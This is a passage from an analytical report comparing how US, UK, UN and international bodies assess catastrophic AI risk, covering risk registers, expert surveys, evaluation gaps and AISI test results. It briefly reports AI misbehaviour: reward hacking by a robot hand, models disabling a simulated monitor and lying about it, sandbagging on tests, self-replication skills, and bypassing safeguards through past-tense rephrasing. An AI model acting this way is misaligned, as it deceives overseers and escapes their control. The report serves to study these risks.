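Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, because it has no physical force of its own, unlike an asteroid or a bomb. People may use it deliberately to cause a catastrophe, or it may influence an important system in ways that nobody intended. They thought an AI system was unlikely to launch nuclear weapons by itself. They considered it much more likely that a faulty system would wrongly report an enemy attack to a leader, who would then retaliate.

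They explained the unintended route with a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to pick up a ball and rewarded it when a human observer judged that it had succeeded. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers had rewarded the appearance of success because they had no simple way to specify success. The same mistake in a system that runs something important could do great damage before anyone noticed.

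Even so, Willis and colleagues concluded that there was inadequate evidence that AI would lead to a global catastrophe within the period they studied. They had already reported that there was very little evidence, so this conclusion doesn't support the view that the risk is negligible any more than the view that it is large. Much of the evidence in their AI chapter also concerned systems from 2023 or earlier, such as a chatbot that invented court cases for a lawyer. AI capabilities have changed greatly since then, but the Act does not require another assessment until 2033.

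The most consequential gap in the US catastrophic risk assessment is that its table of countermeasures lists no ways to respond to or recover from an AI catastrophe, though it does for the other five hazards. The table marks response and recovery as not applicable to AI, on the grounds that the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. It does list options for making an AI catastrophe less likely, including pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. Yet the annex that Congress ordered assumes a collapse of services, whatever the cause, and many of the same response and recovery measures would help after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid.

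The government kept some distance from the assessment, which carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect the opinion or policy of Homeland Security. The researchers nonetheless expected FEMA to use it in responding to the Act. The Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports, so the department could not have used it to demand anything of AI companies. The researchers mainly recommend more research, international dialogue, and plans for those risks that have adequate evidence behind them, which would leave AI among the last to get a plan. None of these recommendations ties a finding about AI to a decision. The researchers also say that governments should adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. Because the document covers six hazards, outside readers could focus on whichever interested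 them. Pielke, for example, thought the assessment well done but concentrated on its finding that climate change is not an existential risk.

### How Britain's register scores a risk

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and its main readers are emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. A companion document, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), describes the government's approach as "transparent by default" but acknowledges that it does not publish some highly sensitive subjects or list them individually, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

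For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of it, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They draw on sources such as intelligence, data and past events, and panels of outside experts challenge the scenario. Applying the same standard to every risk stops one department from describing a mild flood while another describes a devastating cyberattack. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill with an unknown disease.

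Officials then place the scenario on a grid. One axis shows impact, from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe effects across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The other shows likelihood in five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which makes it one of the most serious entries in the register. A national power failure also scores 5 for impact but is much less likely.

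The grid's top impact score has no ceiling, so a week without electricity and the end of civilisation would both receive a 5. Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but that of deliberate attacks over two, because attackers' methods change faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, gives like-for-like comparison as a reason for using one likelihood scale for both. But if an attack has a 5% chance of happening in two years and the threat stays constant, it has about a 12% chance in five. A flood and a cyberattack at the same height on the grid may therefore differ in likelihood by more than a factor of two over the same period.

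### Where AI appears, and what is missing

The grid is for *acute* risks, meaning separate events that call for an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. Officials class AI as a *chronic* risk, a continuing challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and microbes' growing resistance to drugs are also classed as chronic. The government assesses chronic risks by a different method in its Chronic Risks Analysis, so AI has no position of its own on the grid.

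AI still affects the scores of other risks. Whenever officials update the register, those responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks could make it worse. For cyberattacks, the guide notes that AI can automate an attack, speed it up, and let less skilled people carry it out. The 2026 edition also added three risks that reflect growing dependence on technology: a general failure of digital systems, the loss of data infrastructure through an attack, and its loss by other means.

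This arrangement works reasonably well for misuse, since somebody is already responsible for the risk of an attack, whether or not it uses AI. It works less well for loss of control, because the classification treats AI as a slow pressure on other things, while an unreleased AI model that copies itself to outside computers is a sudden event that needs a response within hours. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by counting both slow and sudden harms as global catastrophic risk, but this made their comparison much vaguer.

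The complaint that the register leaves out too much goes back at least to January 2021, when the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published John Raine's article "Half of the national risk register is missing". Mengesha and colleagues cite the article in arguing that preparations for one scenario rarely work well for another. Their example is pandemic influenza, which headed the British register from 2008 to 2020. When a pandemic did arrive, the government's plans had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

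Mengesha and colleagues add that the assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks more than two years away and events less likely than once in 100,000 years. They rely on sources from 2018 and 2021, and the official guide now sets the first limit at five years for non-malicious risks. Their broader objection still holds, because officials set aside the most extreme versions of a scenario before scoring and cannot place a scenario on the grid without a likelihood. The method is therefore least suited to unprecedented events with very large consequences.

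Officials have partly answered the criticism. The pandemic entry now covers an unknown disease, and the government says it prepares for common consequences, such as disruption to essential services, whatever the cause. AI is classed as a chronic risk and has no comparable entry for a system with unknown abilities.

### What happens when small probabilities multiply

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is a way to estimate the likelihood of something that has never happened. Analysts break a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the previous ones have occurred, and multiply the results. The method became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and engineers later used it to find sequences of failures that could damage a nuclear reactor's core, as in a well-known 1975 American study.

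Take an AI-assisted attack on a regional power grid within the next two years, with invented numbers:

- Attackers obtain an AI model that can break into grid control systems: 0.5.
- If they obtain one, they use it against this grid: 0.2.
- If they use it, the attack causes a regional blackout: 0.1.
- If there is a blackout, it lasts long enough to kill many people: 0.3.

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%. If each of the four estimates were half the true value, the true chance would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as high. The last column of the table shows where each result would fall on the British likelihood scale.

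| Assumption about the four factors | Chance of the disaster | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Every factor is half as large | 0.02% | 1 |
| The original estimates | 0.3% | 2 |
| Every factor is twice as large | 4.8% | 3 |

One expert could easily halve the original estimate of the chance that attackers will use a new tool, and another could double it, a fourfold difference. If they disagreed this much about all four steps, their results would differ by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 and span three of the five bands.

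Errors often cancel out. If each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the true value, and the errors are independent, all four will err in the same direction only one time in eight. The errors may well not be independent for AI, because one mistaken belief about how fast AI is improving would affect several steps at once.

A common cause can also raise the risk itself. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly, making every factor 50% higher than originally estimated, or slowly, making every factor 50% lower. The average of each factor is unchanged, so an analyst who multiplies the averages still gets 0.3%. But the chance of disaster is about 1.5% if progress is fast and 0.02% if it is slow, so the true average is nearly 0.8%.

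If a government publishes only "0.3%", readers cannot tell which step is the weakest guess or whether the analysts allowed for common causes. If the next edition gives 0.6%, they cannot tell whether attackers have acquired better tools or the defences have deteriorated. Publishing all four factors, each with a range and its evidence, would let outsiders replace the numbers they dispute. It would also give each step its own warning indicator and help with prevention. For example, if cutting remote access to control rooms halved the third factor, it would halve the whole risk, even if the other three estimates were badly wrong.

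The probability of a single pathway is also a poor guide to the total risk from AI. Ten independent pathways with a 0.3% chance each would together have a chance of about 3%, and that figure still leaves out pathways nobody has thought of. Analysts can also make a pathway look too unlikely by dividing it into too many steps. If an analyst splits a step with a 50% chance into three smaller steps and cautiously gives each one 50%, the combined chance falls to 12.5%, even though the analyst has learned nothing new.

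*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method is harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. An engineer can divide an electricity network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not imagine, and its behaviour can change when developers retrain it. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

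They propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, rather than exact figures. Assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace how each could lead to harm in society, writing down every assumption, and a workbook combines their estimates into a report card. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the result can still be very uncertain when assessors lack knowledge. If an assessor knows each of four factors only to within a factor of ten, their product could be off by a factor of up to 10,000.

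Willis and colleagues faced the same shortage of evidence and chose not to make probabilities central. Both teams want analysts to trace the chain of causes, but they disagree about whether to attach numbers to it. Numbers are worth attaching where they help people choose between precautions, but they are more likely to mislead when officials use the total to rank AI against asteroids.

### Asking 272 experts

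Another way to get numbers is to ask experts directly. Saeri and colleagues did this in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings without pressure to agree with the most senior person in the room.

The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. They considered 24 AI risks, from discrimination to weapons, but each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts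 did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions against AI risks, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

Without new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Among the leading risks, competition between developers had the largest relative drop, from about 17% to 7%, which suggests that the experts thought governments could reduce this risk.

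A 10% chance over five years would score 4 for likelihood in the British register, the same as a pandemic, yet the register's grid has no AI entry. The comparison is rough, since British officials score the impact on one country and Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe by a different list of harms. But if the experts are approximately right, it is a serious mistake to treat AI only as a slow pressure on other risks.

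There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. About 20% of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. Letting people rate only their own subjects ensured that they had some knowledge, but it may have selected those most concerned about each risk. In later rounds, participants' earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easier not to reconsider them.

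The averages don't show how much the experts disagree. If 80 experts put a risk at 2% and 20 put it at 60%, the average is 13.6%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Their range of about 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

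Readers also can't add the 18 figures together. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, that chance could be close to the highest single figure, about 22%. The categories do overlap, for instance on AI-designed bioweapons. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance and warn readers not to infer it.

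Willis and colleagues raised doubts in 2024 about questioning experts on very new risks, and those doubts apply here too. Repeated rounds can clear up confusion about a question but do not make up for the fact that nobody has experience with such risks. The results are more useful for comparing risks within the survey than as absolute probabilities, because some biases affect all the answers similarly. The comparisons are still imperfect because different people rated different risks.

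### Planning for responses instead of scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose *capability-based planning*, which doesn't require governments to settle the probabilities first. Officials look across many possible crises and ask which abilities a government would need in most of them. Defence planners have worked this way for decades. Britain already tests 23 general response capabilities in its National Capabilities Assessment, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that it lacks a suitable set of AI scenarios.

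They supplied 28 scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model already in use or cutting off computing power. For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: does the crisis call for this capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? They then score how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others.

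Officials can apply different rules to the same answers when choosing measures. A cautious government might choose those that help in many scenarios and rarely do damage. Another might consider only measures that would stop a crisis outright, or only those needed in the very worst cases. In the small pilot, getting institutions to act and working with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright. Getting institutions to act met that standard in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

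Raters judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities they examined. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis, but some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had most of them might still be unable to respond. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would work together only 28% of the time.

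These results are tentative, because the pilot was small and only the research team supplied ratings. Counting every scenario equally also in effect treats them as equally likely, so adding five more cyberattacks to the set would make cyber defences look more valuable. And when money is short, someone still has to choose between a capability that helps slightly in 20 scenarios and one that is essential in two.

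The approach nevertheless fills the cell that the RAND researchers marked as not applicable. Officials can decide which agency would take charge without knowing how likely a model is to escape. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and checking which contacts with AI companies, cloud providers and allied governments would work in an emergency. Both steps cost little, but their method does not show when to start building the expensive capabilities. To decide that, a government needs indicators that give more warning time than those capabilities take to build.

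## Assessments by many governments: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Most governments could not develop early warning indicators alone, because they have too few experts who can test a frontier model. Two joint assessments are meant to help them. The International AI Safety Report came out in full in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one for 2027.

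### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the report that the Bletchley summit commissioned in 2023. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), came out in May 2024 and drew on 75 experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100.

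A team of over 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists check early drafts. A complete draft then goes to senior researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an advisory panel of government nominees. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, but the United States did not. The advisers give technical comments, and the writers adopt those they consider appropriate. No government can veto a sentence, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

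The project still depends on people with a stake in the subject. Staff of Britain's AISI run the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses, commented on the draft.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe their job as bringing together the evidence, and the advisory panel endorses no particular approach to regulation. This probably makes it easier for China, India and the European Union to nominate advisers to the same project. The drawback is that the chapters on risk end with hard choices and no advice on how to make them. On loss of control, for example, policymakers learn that keeping AI out of critical systems would sacrifice some of its benefits, and letting it in could be dangerous if safeguards fail. Some readers infer recommendations anyway.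 When Bengio presented the first full edition at the start of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a picture caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) described the report as pushing for tighter regulation.

The January 2025 edition covered a wide range of problems, including bias, copyright and environmental damage. The team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. Between the two editions, in October and November 2025, the team released two short "key updates", one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

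### Strong and weak evidence in the 2026 edition

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report considers it well established that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The report identifies no real attack that an AI system carried out alone from start to finish. It also does not establish whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging, since better detection could explain some of the recorded increase. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more, because both can use AI to find software flaws.

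The summary states that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the main text, competition organisers had planted these flaws in real programs. The agent also found some unplanted flaws, but the 77% figure is a poor guide to how many unknown flaws an attacker would find.

There is good evidence about the ability of AI systems to answer technical questions relevant to biological weapons, but much less about how far they help people carry out the work. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2023, British officials found that a comparison between help from AI and internet searches was missing. By 2026, Anthropic had made that comparison, using harmless substitutes for steps in acquiring a weapon. A model without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone. Earlier studies had found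 little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date.

Researchers cannot easily run an experiment to settle whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Helping volunteers to make a real weapon could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments classify much of the relevant data. Meanwhile, specialised AI tools for biology are spreading with few restrictions. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

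Loss of control is the risk with the least evidence and the most disagreement. The International AI Safety Report lists much the same conditions for it as British officials did in 2023: the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives the opportunity. By 2026, some experiments were relevant to the first two. When researchers told models to reach a goal at all costs, some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models scored lower on a test after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.

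These experiments took place in artificial settings, and the models often failed in basic ways. They could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. The team concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. It found too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would become dangerous as systems improved.

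The *International AI Safety Report* covers only evidence published before December 2025, and part of it was soon out of date. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the top score on a test of reproducing known software flaws rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The makers of the Firefox browser, with help from advanced models, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

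### The evaluation gap

Much of the uncertainty comes from the evaluation gap between test results and real-world performance. Many tests do not measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice exam, for instance, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut that would not work elsewhere. Other faults appear only with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also cannot foresee every way people will use a model. Some users have bypassed safeguards just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

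Estimates of how long a task AI can complete also depend on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. GO-Science's figure of 12 hours for February 2026 is much higher partly because it counts tasks that AI completes only half the time. An agency that tracks this indicator has to decide whether its concern is AI that usually succeeds or AI that sometimes does. Succeeding sometimes may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

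Test results can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model may score too well because it saw the questions during training, or because the test leaves out the complications of real work. On the other hand, outside groups that gave some models better supporting software found greater hacking ability than tests before release had. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

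Officials cannot correct for the error in a test score when they do not know whether the score is too high or too low, and when the error may change with each new model. They could correct for a constant error, such as a test that always overstated an ability by a fifth.

### Acting too early or too late

AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

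Rules based on computing power show how an early decision can become outdated. Some governments impose extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so a model trained with less than the set amount may be as capable as one trained with more.

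Several developers faced this dilemma in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. This approach makes sense when a precaution imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, as a filter on dangerous questions usually is. It makes even more sense before the release of an open-weight model, because developers cannot recall the model afterward.

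Another option is to agree on thresholds in advance, as "if-then" commitments. These are hardest to write for loss of control, because researchers cannot yet say what level of capability would justify compulsory measures.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in 2025. That September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* that it would be the world's "early warning system". The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel. The panel studies both the benefits and the risks of AI, but the General Assembly excluded military uses from its scope.

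The panel's best-known warning came from Bengio at the launch. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. The panel's agreed text is more cautious. It states that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

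Neither statement includes a probability. Few technologies come with a guarantee, but nobody can yet show that a frontier model meets a numerical standard of reliability, as engineers often have to do for systems in other industries where failures can kill.

The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Even governments with experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Developers set their own risk thresholds, and outsiders have no standard way to verify them. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries combined have 10%. Almost every government therefore has to take test-based indicators on trust. Neither joint assessment solves this problem, because both rely mainly on research by others.

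### Does consensus make a warning better?

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Role of governments | 29 countries nominated advisers, who commented on the draft | Members do not represent their governments |
| Last word on the text | The writing team, under one chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
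| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI, except military uses |
| Full reports | January 2025 and February 2026 | First due in 2027 |
| United States | No nominee in 2026, though American researchers and companies contributed | Two American members, serving as individuals |

The two assessments are less separate than the table suggests. Bengio leads both, two of the International AI Safety Report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites the report on the evidence dilemma and other points. Their agreement therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations.

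Ressa told reporters that the panel had deliberately been cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A good argument for this caution is that if scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran all accept a finding, it is hard to dismiss as one government's propaganda or one company's marketing. This matters most to countries that cannot test models and have no other way to judge between rival claims.

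But requiring agreement also filters out some true warnings. In the earlier example, waiting for a second independent indicator made an alarm far more likely to be right. It also nearly doubled the share of missed catastrophes, from 10% to 19%, because each indicator catches 90% of real cases but both together catch only 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Warnings about new dangers are the most likely to be lost, because the evidence is recent and scientists still dispute it. This may be why the text the panel agreed on differs from what Bengio said at the launch.

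A report can avoid some of the dilution by publishing disagreements. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find human extinction from loss of control plausible and others do not. They trace the dispute to different expectations about future capabilities, behaviour and deployment. They do not need unanimity. The UN panel also has a mandate to record disagreements, and its members do not have to endorse every point.

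Delay is harder to avoid. The newest evidence in the 2026 edition was about two months old on publication. If the next edition comes out a year later, that evidence will be 14 months old by then. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, the tasks become 4 to 11 times as long in 14 months. If updates came out every six months with the same two-month lag, the newest evidence in the latest update would never be more than eight months old. In eight months, the tasks become 2.2 to 4 times as long.

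The key updates of autumn 2025 were one attempt to shorten the wait. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something similar for the UN. Working groups would report every six months and issue special reports on urgent subjects, publishing each as a preliminary draft once the group had approved it. The UN panel plans short briefs between its annual reports. The topics it has named include the environment, child safety and financial markets. They do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, but the panel can add topics.

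Even a six-month cycle would be too slow for some warnings, because open-weight models can catch up with closed ones at hacking in as little as four months. A joint report can give governments a common understanding of the risks, but a timely warning about a particular model has to come from someone who tests that model.

### What governments did next

The UN panel published its preliminary report five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the launch, Guterres urged governments not to wait, UN News (2026) reported. The panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

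On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that 22 leaders endorsed it. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not name those thresholds.

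The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). All but the United States had nominated advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. This suggests that governments join a shared assessment more readily than a demand for rules, which supports the decision to leave recommendations out of that report. But the call lacks the support of the United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models.

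It is unclear how much the joint assessments influenced the call. The leaders cited warnings from scientists, but also recent incidents. In one, in July, AI programs that had got past testing safeguards breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted governments to go further. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the leaders' appeals but said the situation required practical solutions. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

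At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that his aims included comparable assessments, common terminology and more capacity for countries to run their own safety tests. However, the call he announced at the close was only for governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be responsible for pressing governments to meet the deadline.

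## Test results as warning indicators: the UK Frontier AI Trends Report

On 18 December 2025, AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overall account of its own test results. The report draws on two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that AISI had until then shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

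In a factsheet, the AI Security Institute said the government published the report to improve public understanding, build trust, and bring tested evidence to a debate full of hype. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the findings as neither a prediction nor an assessment of the real-world risks of AI, and the report makes no policy recommendations. The results cover what AI systems could do in controlled tests, and such capabilities are usually an early step in a risk pathway.

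AI companies give AISI access to their models under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News. Testers sent requests to models that stayed on the companies' computers, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. They often could not retrain a model to see what else it might do. They ran most tasks ten times on each model. Readers can follow the best score over time, but they cannot repeat the test or tell whose model achieved the score, because AISI withheld the details of its most sensitive tests and did not name the models or companies behind its results.

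### Four indicators and the links they track

| Indicator | Earlier result | Result in 2025 | Link in a pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | Just over 10% in early 2024 | About 50% | AI does part of an attacker's work |
| Non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with using the internet alone | None given | 4.7 times as high | AI helps an unskilled person plan practical work |
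| Self-replication tasks completed | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% | AI copies itself beyond its developer's control |
| Expert time needed to get round safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later | An attacker obtains AI without working safeguards |

In the hacking tests, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a short piece of text hidden there. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. The "apprentice" label is approximate, because it means less than a year of experience in the report's summary and one to three years in its glossary. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete a task meant for someone with more than ten years' experience.

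These are short, separate exercises. AISI also built a simulated company network with nine stages and reported results for the first three. Models increasingly completed the easiest of those three but seldom the other two. So at the end of 2025, the indicator reflected the tools available to an attacker more than their chance of success against a real, staffed network.

For biology, AISI asked people without relevant expertise to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who used the internet, with an uncertainty range of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as making success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would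 mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times as likely. AISI did not give the two success rates alongside the figure, so readers could not convert the odds into probabilities.

AISI also stated that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with help from a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The heaviest users may also have been the most determined, which could explain their success. This evidence is the closest to real harm, but the report gives the least detail about it. A separate test compared models with experts at troubleshooting experiments. The experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, at about 83%. None of these tests covers the other obstacles to an attack, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention.

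The self-replication figure comes from 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, which AISI designed to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks are simplified versions of real steps, such as buying computing power. Models did best at the early steps and struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there. An average score does not show this difference between steps. A model that succeeded at four successive steps 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time would average 60%, but would have less than a 9% chance of completing all four in a row. Even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself without being told to, and in 2025 AISI had no evidence of any model doing so.

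To assess safeguards, AISI measures how long its experts take to find a method that bypasses a model's protections for a wide range of harmful requests. It compared only two models, and only on biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds, and found that the time rose from minutes to hours. The press release presented this single comparison as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Basic methods still worked on some other recent models, and AISI eventually bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. More capable models were not reliably better protected, because protection depended mainly on the company's effort. The measure also matters less once an open-weight model has the same abilities.

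### How fast the hacking indicator moved

Since the report came out, AISI has closely tracked the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete unaided. Its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

Over one year, the length of task that models can complete would grow from one hour to about 2.8 hours at the slower rate and 5.3 hours at a doubling every five months. Suppose a country wants new defences in place before models can do a 40-hour working week of hacking on their own. Starting from one hour, it has about three and a half years at the slower rate, but only two years and three months at the faster one. A three-year programme would finish about six months early at the slower rate and nine months late at the faster one.

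AISI estimated the faster rate internally in February but did not publish it until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not yet tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates that figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling every 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These are useful checks, but all three groups use METR's general method, so their estimates may share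 its faults. For example, how long a task takes people doesn't always match how hard it is for AI.

AISI's tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the limit of a model's abilities. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

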